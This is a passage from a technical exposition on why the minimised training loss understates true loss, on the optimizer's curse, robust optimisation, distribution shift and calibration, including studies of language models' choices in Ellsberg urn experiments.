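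Even if we knew a forecaster was ambiguity-averse, we could not infer her ambiguity set from the fit. Montiel Olea, Rush and colleagues (2022), in *The Out-of-Sample Prediction Error of the √LASSO and Related Estimators*, derive the square-root LASSO from another set of distributions. They count two distributions as close if every linear forecast makes similar errors under both, allowing larger differences for forecasts with larger penalties. For many penalties, the resulting balls are larger than Wasserstein balls of the same radius, but they give the same estimator.

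### How quickly the penalty should fade

How a forecaster's penalty changes with sample size is another clue. With a fixed prior, the ridge weight is α/n. For the robust forecaster, the matching ridge weight shrinks in proportion to √δ once the average loss and the coefficients have stabilised. How fast δ should shrink depends on her purpose in using the ball.

Blanchet and colleagues choose the smallest ball in which, with a probability of, say, 95%, the true coefficients are optimal for at least one distribution. This is a weaker demand than requiring the ball to contain the true distribution, so √δ can shrink like 1/√n when the number of inputs is fixed. In their experiments this rule performed about as well as cross-validation and didn't need repeated fitting. If the radius is instead set by a standard guarantee that a Wasserstein ball contains the true distribution, it shrinks only like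 n^(−1/d), where d is the number of inputs. Montiel Olea and colleagues also want their ball to contain the true distribution, but their looser notion of closeness allows a rate of roughly n^(−1/4) for squared error, whatever the number of inputs.

| Reason for the penalty | Factor by which the weight falls when n grows from 100 to 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Fixed prior | 100 |
| Ball that makes the true coefficients plausible | 10 |
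| Ball of distributions with similar forecast errors | About 3 |
| Wasserstein ball that contains the truth, 10 inputs | About 1.6 |

A weight that falls a hundredfold would therefore suggest a prior, and one that falls tenfold would suggest a ball. This evidence is rather weak, though, because a neutral forecaster may adopt a new prior for each problem, and an averse forecaster need not follow any of these rules. People usually tune the weight by cross-validation, in which case its rate of decline reflects what predicted well and is little evidence of anyone's attitude to ambiguity.

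### The attitude of a trained system

So far, "neutral" and "averse" have described the criterion that selects θ. A trained system may also make decisions, and its attitude to ambiguity can differ from the criterion's. Suppose developers train a language model by minimising average loss on text in which most people prefer an urn with known contents to one with unknown contents. To predict this text well, the model has to reproduce that preference. A neutral criterion can therefore produce a system that gives ambiguity-averse answers.

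The connection is closer when training rewards the decisions themselves. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) starts from the finding that agents with memory, trained across many tasks, come to behave like ideal Bayesians who maximise only expected reward and are therefore ambiguity-neutral. In the paper's experiments, agents trained with a modified procedure became sensitive to ambiguity.

For language models, the most direct evidence comes from an urn experiment in *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion parameters), Llama 3.1, and Olmo 3 (7 billion parameters). Some of these models can write out their reasoning before answering, and the researchers compared versions with and without this step. In a typical prompt, one urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 in an unspecified ratio. Drawing red from either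 urn paid $30, and the model had to pick one urn. The researchers varied the prize and wording, randomised the order of the urns, and recorded how often each model chose the urn with the known ratio.

Someone picking between the urns at random would choose the known one half the time. Most of the models chose it almost every time, a much stronger preference than people typically show. One version of Olmo 3 mostly followed the order in which the urns appeared, which made it seem neutral. The larger Qwen3 model was erratic and gave quite different results with and without reasoning.

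Caution about known odds doesn't explain this pattern, at least for the smaller Qwen3 model. With reasoning switched on, it almost always took the option with the higher expected value when choosing between a sure sum and a gamble worth 5–15% more or less on average. It still had a substantial preference for the known urn.

But these choices don't establish ambiguity aversion in the sense of the theories above. In the sample prompt, only red pays, so a neutral chooser who thought that 49% of the balls in the unknown urn were red would pick the known urn every time. Ellsberg asked about both colours to rule out this explanation. A chooser who thinks the urns are equally good also has to break the tie. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3, took a gamble in at least 94% of trials when it had the higher expected value and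 in at most 10% when it had the lower. When the gamble and a sure sum had equal expected values, most of the models tested took the sure sum. A similar tendency to break ties towards the safer-looking option could push the urn results close to 100%, even if the models would switch to the unknown urn for an extra cent.

A better test would ask about both colours and make the unknown urn pay more, say $35 against $30 for the known urn. A neutral chooser who values money in proportion to its amount might turn down the unknown urn for one colour, but never for both. Raising the unknown urn's prize until the model switches to it would then measure how strong the model's aversion is. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) uses this kind of stepwise method to measure attitudes to risky bets in nine models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6.

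Familiarity with the puzzle is another problem, since Ellsberg's urns appear in many textbooks. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) asked four older models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B) a question about ambiguity aversion, and all four gave the typical human answer every time. People are far from unanimous, so the models may have learned which answer is typical.

Wording can also change a model's choices a lot. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) analyses 11,519 choices between safe and risky options, worded as either gains or losses. The share of safe choices was 27 to 79 percentage points lower with the loss wording. Letting the models read more about the options first narrowed the gap for some, but GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick still had gaps of 28 to 66 points. Tak and colleagues also found that telling the smaller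 Qwen3 model to act sad made it choose the known urn slightly more often, while shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with sadness had the opposite effect.

Prompted choices can therefore show how a model tends to answer a certain kind of question, which matters to anyone who relies on it for such decisions, but not whether its developers trained it with a neutral or an averse criterion. Even in people, a preference for the known urn need not come from any of the criteria economists have proposed. In *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2022) ran an experiment very close to Ellsberg's, but designed it so that none of the classical models of ambiguity aversion could account for choices like those his subjects had made. Their own subjects made much the same choices.

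## Why the minimised loss understates the true loss

The average loss that ERM minimises tends to understate the loss the forecaster should expect on the next flat. For the three flats at the start, the fitted slope was 2 and the average loss was 2/3. Suppose again that rents follow a line plus noise with variance 1, and that x² averages 2. Over repeated samples with the same three floor areas, the minimised average loss has a mean of 2/3. The best possible slope has a true risk of 1, and the fitted slopes have a true risk of 4/3 on average. If she reports the minimised loss as her expected loss, her figure is therefore on average half the true risk, even though the new flats come from the same distribution as the old ones.

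### Choosing and measuring with the same data

This happens with any loss and any model. Let θ★ be the parameter with the lowest true risk and θ̂ the one that ERM selects. On every sample, R_{p_n}(θ̂) ≤ R_{p_n}(θ★), because θ̂ has the lowest average loss on that sample. Since θ★ doesn't depend on the sample, its average loss has a mean of R_{p★}(θ★). No parameter has a lower true risk than θ★, so

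E[R_{p_n}(θ̂)] ≤ R_{p★}(θ★) ≤ E[R_{p★}(θ̂)].

For a slope fixed in advance, the average loss on the sample is an unbiased estimate of the true loss. But if we also use that sample to choose the slope, we tend to choose one whose sample loss the noise has lowered. The left-hand gap makes the reported loss too low, and the right-hand gap is the extra loss from not knowing θ★. Each gap is 1/3 in the three-flat example. Correcting for one gap need not help with the other. *Valuing Winners*, a 2026 paper on choosing the best option in a randomised experiment, shows that the best correction depends on whether the aim is to estimate the winner's value accurately or to choose a better option.

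Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, derive the bias from Jensen's inequality. For each θ the risk is linear in p, so the lowest achievable risk, min_θ R_p(θ), is a concave function of p. The empirical distribution averages to p★ over repeated samples, so the expected minimum empirical risk is at most the minimum risk under p★. Concavity also implies that more data can't increase the bias. The empirical distribution of n + 1 points is the average of the n + 1 distributions obtained by leaving out one point, so the expected minimum is at least as high with n + 1 points as with n.

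The bias can be very large when a model has many coefficients. Suppose least squares fits 90 features to 100 observations whose noise has variance 1. The noise is a vector in 100 dimensions, with an expected squared length of 1 in each. Least squares fits the part of the noise that lies in the 90 dimensions spanned by the features. Only the noise in the other 10 dimensions remains as error, so the expected average loss is 10/100 = 0.10. For new responses at the same inputs, the old noise in the fit contributes an expected squared error of 90 and the new noise adds 100, so the expected average loss is 190/100 = 1.90.

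The minimised loss understates the true loss even more when the inputs are new. Some combinations of features hardly vary in the sample, so least squares estimates their effects badly, and these errors matter because the combinations do vary in new cases. With 100 training cases, 90 independent standard normal features and a noise variance of 1, the expected squared error on a new case is 1 + 90/(100 − 90 − 1) = 11.

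| Observations | Average loss on the sample | New responses, same inputs | New responses, fresh inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 11.00 |
| 200 | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 1.09 | 1.10 |

### The optimizer's curse

The reported loss can be too low even when the choice of model does no harm. Suppose ten models all have a true risk of 0.30, so no choice is worse than another, and a test estimates each risk with independent normal noise of standard deviation 0.1. The lowest of the ten estimates averages about 0.15, which is about 0.15 below the chosen model's true risk.

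*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and studied it for decisions in general. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints its examples. When the options are equally good, the expected disappointment is 0.56 standard deviations of the noise for two options, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. It is smaller when the options differ in value, but the 2006 paper overstated the reduction. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction raised the figure from 0.22 to 0.54. At a spacing of two standard deviations it is 0.21, even though the decision-maker picks the best option 92% of the time.

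Shared errors reduce the disappointment because they raise or lower the estimates for all the options together. This is why ERM can search infinitely many slopes without infinite bias. Nearby slopes make similar errors on the same flats, so the bias in least squares depends on the number of coefficients, not the number of slopes.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post on the same problem in decision trees, stresses that the decision-maker is not necessarily choosing badly. The harm comes from using the inflated value in a further decision. For example, if an existing method of forecasting rents has a known risk of 1, the forecaster with three flats would replace it because her minimised loss is 2/3, and would do worse on average.

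*What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) estimates the size of this effect in 5,610 decisions about transport infrastructure projects, with up to 33 alternatives each. Total costs exceeded the estimates by $2.77 billion. The paper attributes only about 24% of this to a general tendency to underestimate costs, and the rest to selecting the alternatives that looked cheapest. The split depends on the paper's statistical model, since nobody observes what the rejected alternatives would have cost.

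### Averaging over a correct prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to put a prior on the true values, update it with the estimates, and choose by posterior mean. Suppose the true distribution p is drawn from the forecaster's prior, and Q is her posterior. Then, given the data, the expected true risk of each θ is R_{p_Q}(θ). This also holds for the θ she chooses, because her choice depends only on the data, so her true loss equals, on average, the loss she expects.

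An unbiased estimate of the loss is right on average over samples for a fixed θ, but this guarantee doesn't apply when she uses the sample to choose θ. A posterior mean still works in that case, because it is right on average over the possible truths for a fixed sample.

In the example with ten models, suppose the true risks now vary around 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same as the noise. The lowest estimate averages about 0.08. Each model's posterior mean is halfway between its estimate and 0.30, so on average the forecaster expects the model with the lowest estimate to have a true risk of 0.19, and on average it does. She still picks that model, because moving every estimate halfway towards 0.30 doesn't change their order.

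When the noise differs between models, the decision-maker may not choose the one with the lowest estimated risk. Suppose model A has an estimated risk of 0.10 with a noise standard deviation of 0.2, and model B has an estimated risk of 0.15 with a noise standard deviation of 0.05. Their posterior mean risks are 0.26 and 0.18, so she chooses B, although A has the lower estimate.

The forecaster in this argument is ambiguity-neutral, yet the curse doesn't affect her, so the fault in plain ERM lies in using p_n as the belief. With 90 features, someone certain of p_n and someone who holds the Bayesian bootstrap posterior both report 0.10. The second person perceives plenty of ambiguity, but the guarantee doesn't cover her because her prior has infinite total mass, so the true distribution could not have been drawn from it.

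Ambiguity aversion wouldn't correct her underestimate either. If she considered every reweighting of the sample and reported the worst expected loss at the least-squares fit, she would report the largest squared error among the 100 observations. That is typically below 1, still far below 1.90, because the distributions she considers contain only data points that the fit has already adapted to.

The guarantee depends on having a good prior, and Ben-Haim asks where a decision-maker is supposed to get one. It also holds only on average over possible true distributions, so under one particular p★, a forecaster with a reasonable prior may still be disappointed on average over samples.

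### What a penalty repairs

A ridge penalty replaces p_n with a mixture of the sample and imaginary data. Suppose the 90 features are uncorrelated in the sample, each with a mean square of 1, and the true coefficients are independent normal draws with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2. The best ridge weight is then 0.25, which corresponds to adding 25 imaginary observations to the 100 real ones and multiplies every least-squares coefficient by 0.8. Compared with least squares, the average loss on the sample rises from 0.10 to 0.28, and the expected error on new responses at the same inputs falls from 1.90 to 1.72.

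The penalty improves the fit, but the average loss on the sample is still far below the true loss. A forecaster who trusts the mixture should instead report her risk under the mixture. With a standard normal p_0, this risk is 1.00 on average, which is still too low because the imaginary responses have variance 1 and the real ones have variance 4.6. If she gives the imaginary responses a variance of 4.6 as well, her reported risk rises to 1.72, which is correct. This change adds only a constant to her criterion, so it corrects the reported loss without changing her coefficients.

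Suppose she keeps this p_0 and the 25 imaginary observations, but the true coefficients have a different spread.

| Standard deviation of the true coefficients | Average loss on the sample | Loss she reports under the mixture | Expected error on new responses | The same for least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 1.14 | 1.58 | 1.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 1.72 | 1.72 | 1.90 |
| 0.5 | 1.04 | 4.74 | 2.48 | 1.90 |

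She is still too optimistic if the features are useless, and too pessimistic if they matter more than she thought. In that second case, the penalty also makes her forecasts worse than least squares would.

A forecaster who doubts her p_0 can measure the loss on data she didn't use for fitting. Iyengar and colleagues review the options. Splitting the data leaves less of it for fitting. Cross-validation with five groups fits each time on only 80% of the data, which makes the estimated loss too high. Leaving out one observation at a time largely avoids this but requires n extra fits. Their own criterion uses a formula to estimate the bias and adds the estimate to the minimised loss. In least squares with known noise, a correction of this kind adds 2 × 90/100 = 1.80 to the average loss of 0.10, which gives the correct 1.90 for new responses at the same inputs.

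The criterion was tested on a portfolio of 40 assets with 100 observations, using DRO with a ball around p_n. The average loss on the sample is lowest by construction when the radius is zero, so choosing the radius to minimise that average could never give a positive one. The true expected loss was lowest at a positive radius, which the criterion identified.

Held-out data are less of a safeguard when the loss itself is partly a guess. We can compute the loss of every slope on a held-out flat, but for a held-out patient we see only the outcome of the treatment she received, so researchers often use a model to estimate the outcomes of the others. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 *Management Science* papers on data-driven decisions. All but two evaluated their decision rules in a way that is exposed to the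 winner's curse. The papers commonly defended their evaluations on the grounds that the model was accurate, treatments had been assigned at random, the model family was correct, or the sample had been split. Bastani and colleagues show that large, spurious benefits can appear even when all four are true.

### Optimised portfolios and equal weights

Portfolio choice is the best-known case of this problem outside machine learning. In Harry Markowitz's standard method, an investor estimates the means, variances and correlations of asset returns, then finds the portfolio weights with the best trade-off between mean and variance. In 1989 Richard Michaud called such optimisers "estimation-error maximizers". They put the most money into assets with high estimated returns and low estimated variances, whose estimates are the most likely to be too favourable.

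In 2009, Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 portfolio optimisation methods, including Markowitz's, with dividing the money equally among the assets. Across seven datasets, none was consistently better than equal weights by Sharpe ratio (average return above the safe rate, divided by its standard deviation), by the sure return an investor would accept instead, or by the amount of trading. For a dataset of US industry sectors, the Markowitz portfolio had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38 on the data that determined its weights and 0.08 on later data, compared with 0.19 for equal weights. They estimated that the Markowitz method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal weights with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50.

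Some of the 14 methods were Bayesian or shrank the estimates, so replacing p_n with some other belief isn't enough. But equal weighting doesn't count against trusting a single distribution. An investor who believes that all assets have the same mean, variance and correlations maximises expected utility by choosing equal weights. Her belief is certainly false, but the weights she chooses don't change with the noise in the sample.

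Later work disputed how general the result is. Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington argued in 2010 that the poor results came from estimating expected returns from short rolling samples. With longer samples, or even with crude but plausible assumptions about returns, their optimised portfolios usually beat equal weights. Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek objected in 2012 that the original comparison had set very high target returns for the Markowitz portfolios, which magnified the estimation error. Jun Tu and Guofu Zhou had meanwhile combined equal weights with optimised ones and outperformed equal weights in most of their tests. Their combination works much like a penalty that pulls the weights towards equality instead of towards zero. The improvements in these papers come mostly from correcting the inputs to the optimiser, which fits the diagnosis that the belief was at fault.

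### Choosing how much robustness to buy

An investor with little data can also change her criterion. Gotoh and colleagues explain why their penalised form of DRO reduced variance with little loss of mean reward in the examples above. For a small robustness parameter δ, their criterion is approximately the mean reward minus δ/2 times its variance. Near the choice with the highest mean, the mean is almost flat, so a small step hardly changes it. The variance usually has a slope there, so a small step in the right direction reduces it by much more than it reduces the mean.

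In one dimension, let u be the size of the step, a the curvature of the mean and s the slope of the variance. The investor maximises −au²/2 − δsu/2, so she chooses u = −δs/(2a). The variance falls by δs²/(2a) and the mean reward by δ²s²/(8a), so she loses δ/4 units of mean reward for each unit of variance she removes. Halving δ halves the reduction in variance but cuts the loss of mean reward to a quarter. With a finite sample, the mean also changes by a term of order δ/n, which can be positive or negative, so a little robustness can sometimes raise the average reward.

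The investor can't estimate this trade-off directly from the sample, because the sample overstates the performance of any choice fitted to it. Gotoh and colleagues use the bootstrap to approximate performance on future data. For each δ, they fit the robust choice to a resample and measure the mean and variance of its reward on the original sample. Averaging over many resamples gives their curve of mean against variance. The resample stands in for the observed data and p_n for the true distribution, so each choice is evaluated on a different distribution from the one it was fitted to. In a simulated inventory problem with 10, 30 and 50 observations, the shape of this curve came closer to the correct one as the sample grew.

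In their portfolio example, the curve suggested a δ between 2 and 5. Ambiguity sets meant to contain the true distribution with 90%, 95% and 99% confidence corresponded to much larger δ values of 55, 58 and 63. Over three later 50-month periods, the portfolios based on these larger values had low variance but lost a lot of expected utility.

An investor who picks δ from this curve isn't necessarily averse to ambiguity. The variance in the curve has two parts: the month-to-month variation in reward for a given portfolio, and the variation in average reward between portfolios fitted to different resamples. The large reduction in variance, achieved with little loss of average reward, comes from the monthly variation, which would remain even if she knew the distribution of returns. An ambiguity-neutral investor with a more strongly curved utility function would want to reduce it too.

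## What happens when the trusted distribution is the wrong one

Held-out data can correct a minimised loss that underestimates the loss on future cases, but only if those cases follow the same distribution as the sample. When the distributions differ (distribution shift), a forecaster can be overconfident even if she measured her loss on held-out data.

Suppose a letting agency trains classifier A to predict whether a flat will stand empty for a month. A is wrong about 5% of flats in the city centre and 45% of flats in the suburbs. In the training data 95% of flats are in the centre, so A's error rate is

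0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.07.

The agency then expands until half of its flats are in the suburbs. A's error rate rises to 0.25, although its accuracy on each kind of flat has not changed.

The shift can also change which classifier is best. Classifier B misclassifies 8% of flats in the centre and 15% in the suburbs. Its error rate under the training distribution is 0.0835, which is higher than A's, so ERM selects A. In the expanded business, B's error rate is 0.115, less than half of A's. B is the better choice whenever more than about 9% of the flats are in the suburbs.

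### More data from the wrong distribution

A larger sample from the old business doesn't help the agency. If it tests A on 100 held-out flats, the measured error rate has a standard error of about 0.026. With 10,000 flats, the standard error falls to about 0.0026. The agency becomes more certain that A's error rate is 0.07 and that A is better than B, but both conclusions are wrong for the flats it now lets.

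*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound on how much worse ERM can perform in deployment than the best possible choice. One term of the bound is L · d, where d is the Wasserstein distance between the training and deployment distributions, and L limits how quickly the loss can change from one data point to another. More data reduce the sampling error, which is a separate term, but not L · d. The paper also constructs a case in which the harm actually grows in proportion to d. In the agency example, A's error rate also rises in proportion to the probability that moves from the centre to the suburbs, so moving 0.45 adds 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18.

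Smooth ambiguity aversion offers little protection, because its effect fades as the posterior concentrates on the training distribution. Suppose the forecaster knows how often A and B are wrong in each area and is unsure only about the suburban share. Her posterior for that share has mean 5% and concentration n, and she is strongly ambiguity-averse, with β = 0.02.

| Observations | Equivalent risk of A | Equivalent risk of B | Choice |
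|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.089 | 0.084 | B |
| 200 | 0.071 | 0.084 | A |
| 2,000 | 0.070 | 0.084 | A |

When she has 20 observations, she makes the choice that will turn out well, but when she has 200 she doesn't, because she has learned the old suburban share too precisely to worry about any other.

A maxmin learner who allows every suburban share from 5% to 50%, and keeps that range fixed as the data accumulate, chooses B however much data she has, because the worst cases are 0.25 for A and 0.115 for B. Li and colleagues observe that most statistical guarantees for DRO instead require the ambiguity set to shrink towards a single distribution as n grows, which makes DRO a remedy for overfitting but not for a large shift. Their own bound allows a fixed radius. It replaces d with the distance from the new distribution to the nearest member of the set, and adds a term that increases with the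 radius.

So someone has to choose the radius, and they can't learn from the sample how the future will differ from it. Li and colleagues note that reliable learning is generally impossible if the shift may be anything, so they ask how partial knowledge of the shift can help. DRO does better when the size of the shift is known but not its direction. When the direction is known but the size is badly underestimated, an alternative called robust satisficing can do better. It sets a target loss and limits how fast the loss may rise above that target as the distribution moves away from the trusted one. An agency that knows it is expanding into the suburbs, for example, knows the direction of the shift.

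### Confidence that matches accuracy

Many classifiers give a probability with each prediction. They are calibrated if the probabilities match how often the predictions are right, so that about 80% of the predictions with a probability of 80% are correct. A common summary is the expected calibration error. If predictions are grouped by their stated probability, this is the average gap between probability and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size.

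The usual training loss favours calibration. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to what actually happened. If an event has probability q and the classifier gives it p, the expected log loss is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

If an event has probability q and a model predicts p, the slope of the expected log loss in p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q. For q = 0.8, the expected loss is 0.50 at p = 0.8, 0.59 at p = 0.6 and 0.64 at p = 0.95. The same applies to groups of predictions. If a classifier assigns 90% confidence to predictions that are right 70% of the time, lowering that confidence to 70% reduces their average log loss from 0.76 to 0.61. A classifier that minimises the true log loss, and is flexible enough to make such changes, must therefore be calibrated.

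All of these expectations are under the training distribution. Suppose A gives every prediction a probability of 93%. It is perfectly calibrated in training, where it is right 93% of the time, but in the expanded business it is right only 75% of the time, so its calibration error is 0.18. A version that gives 95% in the centre and 55% in the suburbs would be calibrated before and after the expansion. Its log loss is lower than A's by only 0.03 in training, where suburban flats are rare, but by 0.28 in the expanded business.

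The better version still works because only the mix of flats has changed. If tenants also start to prefer the suburbs, the same suburban flat will have a different chance of standing empty, and this version's probabilities will be wrong too. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studies language models used to grade answers, gives two conditions under which reweighting the old data can recover the loss in use. The chance of each outcome given the input must stay the same, and every kind of input met in use must also occur in training. The agency could then give each suburban flat a weight of 10 and each central flat a weight of 0.53, and would correctly estimate A's new error rate as 0.25. The estimate would be less precise, since 1,000 flats weighted like this give only about as much precision as 190 equally weighted ones.

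Neural networks have often been overconfident. Temperature scaling, which Chuan Guo and colleagues studied in 2017, is a simple correction that divides a network's scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. That number is fitted on held-out labels, which usually come from the training distribution. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues found worse calibration under shift, even where accuracy partly held up. It also cites a later study by Wiles and colleagues, in which larger models and larger training sets tended to improve both accuracy and calibration.

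*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that older image models went from overconfident to extremely overconfident as the shift grew. Newer models were typically underconfident on familiar data and became better calibrated, or slightly overconfident, under shift. This improvement may not mean that the newer models recognise unfamiliar data. A model that gives its answers a probability of 75% and is right 85% of the time will become better calibrated if its accuracy falls to 75%, even if its probabilities don't change.

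Language models still tend to be overconfident. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), overconfidence was the main failure of Mistral-7B on data unlike its calibration data. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fitted its calibration methods on some languages and tested them on others, for example Romance against non-Romance. The models' probabilities for their own output had an average calibration error of 0.14, which the paper's main method reduced to 0.08. A variant that did well on familiar data had a higher average error than the main method in every family of shifts. When fitted on one set of maths problems and tested on another, the variant did worse than the models' uncorrected probabilities, so a correction fitted under one distribution can do harm under another.

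Two other papers trained models directly for calibration. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on maths problems to state their confidence before and after reasoning. Calibration also improved on science and trivia questions, though a gap remained. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on easy science questions and reports that the model stayed calibrated on harder ones and on common-sense questions. These models are small by 2026 standards, so the results may not carry over to the largest systems.

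### ERM against robust training

If trusting the training distribution is the problem, robust training should beat ERM on shifted data, but whether it does depends heavily on what information about the shift the robust learner is given.

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares methods on five tabular benchmarks by worst-group accuracy, which is a model's lowest accuracy on any group of people or cases. The table shows averages over the five benchmarks, in per cent. Three of the methods assume an opponent who can reweight individual cases, within limits that each method measures differently. Group DRO instead minimises the highest average loss of any group, so it requires a group label for each case.

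| Method | Needs group labels | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| KL-DRO | No | 43.2 |
| ERM | No | 44.7 |
| CVaR-DRO | No | 45.6 |
| χ²-DRO | No | 47.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 71.8 |

The figures for DRO come from an earlier paper, so small differences may reflect details of the set-up. The difference of about 24 points between Group DRO and the best of the other methods is too large to be explained by such details.

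The letting agency's classifiers help explain this. Suppose the opponent may double the weight of any case. He does the most damage by putting the extra weight on the errors, wherever they are, so the worst-case error rate is twice the average, 0.14 for A and 0.167 for B. The learner still chooses A. An opponent who can only reweight whole groups would put all the weight on the suburbs, where A's error rate is 0.45 and B's is 0.15, and the learner would choose B. In practice, robust methods train on smoother losses than the error rate, so the worst case isn't an exact multiple of the average, but the opponent still puts the extra weight on difficult cases in general rather than on the group that is about to grow.

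The tabular paper's method reached 72.6% with groups it estimated itself and 73.7% with the true groups, so true group labels may be unnecessary if the estimated groups are good. However, the method adapts a model pretrained on tables, so some of its lead over ERM may come from the pretraining.

*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports an even larger contrast on an income prediction task with a shift in education. Worst-group accuracy was 8% for ERM, 3% for standard DRO, 56% for Group DRO and 61% for the paper's own method, which also allows for uncertainty about the distribution within each group. Standard DRO's worst-group accuracy stayed near zero at every strength the experimenters tried.

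Protecting a model against changes in the mix of groups doesn't protect it against changes within them. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the species in the minority group of a bird photograph dataset, and most robust methods lost a lot of worst-group accuracy. Training for group robustness can also make a model worse on the majority group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), which mostly trained on only 800 examples, found that Group DRO improved average group accuracy on most datasets but reduced both accuracy and confidence for the majority on one.

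ERM does much better in domain generalisation, where a learner trains on several sources of data and faces an unseen one. Most competing methods here look for features that work in every source, which is a different idea from minimising a worst case. The benchmark DomainBed changed opinion in this field by showing that carefully tuned ERM could match or beat many of them. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports a similar pattern in average accuracies on four of DomainBed's image collections. With the same network, ERM scored 59.8% and the strongest specialised method 61.9%. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for one predictor that is best in every source, scored 52.2%. ERM also reached 61.9% with a different network, a small vision transformer, so changing the network improved accuracy as much as the best change of criterion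 did.

*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for its own method. With the image network frozen, the method had the best accuracy on three benchmarks, with average gains of about 2 to 4 points. When the whole network was fine-tuned and tested on one held-out type of image, the method scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and invariant risk minimisation 95.2%. Scores this high leave little room for a difference, so the test is weaker evidence for ERM than it looks.

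The largest recent comparison is by Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* They trained 7,402 networks on combinations of video, sound, text and other signals, and compared ERM with eight specialised methods. Every method had the same data splits and tuning budget. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the unseen source. The two action-recognition rows use video and sound.

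| Task | ERM | Best specialised method | Trained on the target itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in different kitchens | 59.8 | 64.9 | 71.1 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons | 68.9 | 71.0 | 92.8 |
| Faults in motors | 69.9 | 78.2 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment of speakers | 65.6 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

Dong and colleagues call the improvements over ERM marginal. That is fair for sentiment, but hardly for the motors, where the best method removed more than a quarter of ERM's errors. However, it is hard to know beforehand which method to use. The one that came first in the kitchens came last on the motors, behind ERM. Picking the best of eight after seeing the results also makes the specialised methods look better than they are, for the same reason that the lowest of ten estimated risks is too low. In three of the four rows, training on the right distribution improves on the best specialised method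 by much more than that method improves on ERM.

Two further results suggest when ERM is likely to hold up. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (2026) found that it performs well under moderate shifts when constraints leave few options. This makes sense because an option that is clearly the best of a handful will usually remain the best after a small change. Robust methods do poorly when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which studies such changes, cites evidence that robust methods had been ineffective on real tabular shifts.

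### Predicting a set of probabilities

A learner could also notice when a new case is unlike the training data and trust her distribution less for that case. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) propose such a method in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*. For each case, the method predicts a credal set, which contains every probability distribution that the data leave plausible.

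The method starts from a trained network and its labelled training data. The network represents each case by a list of numbers, and the method gives every training case a weight between 0 and 1 according to how close its list is to that of the new case. The total weight e measures the evidence about the new case, and the weighted share of each class gives a best estimate p̂. The credal set then consists of the class probabilities that every p satisfying

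KL(p̂‖p) ≤ log(1/α)/e

allows, class by class. The user chooses α between 0 and 1 (it has nothing to do with the concentration of a Dirichlet process), and smaller values give wider sets. Here the evidence is local. A million flats in the centre add almost nothing to e for an unusual suburban flat, so its set stays wide, whereas the smooth ambiguity-averse learner's posterior narrows as the total sample grows.

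To choose an option, the decision rule takes the part of each option's loss above a threshold, finds the highest expected value of that part over the credal set, and picks the option for which this value is lowest. The threshold is chosen on held-out data to minimise the average loss over the worst share τ of cases. The parameter α therefore controls caution about ambiguity, while τ separately controls caution about large losses. The rule is maxmin expected utility when τ = 1 and relies entirely on p̂ when α = 1.

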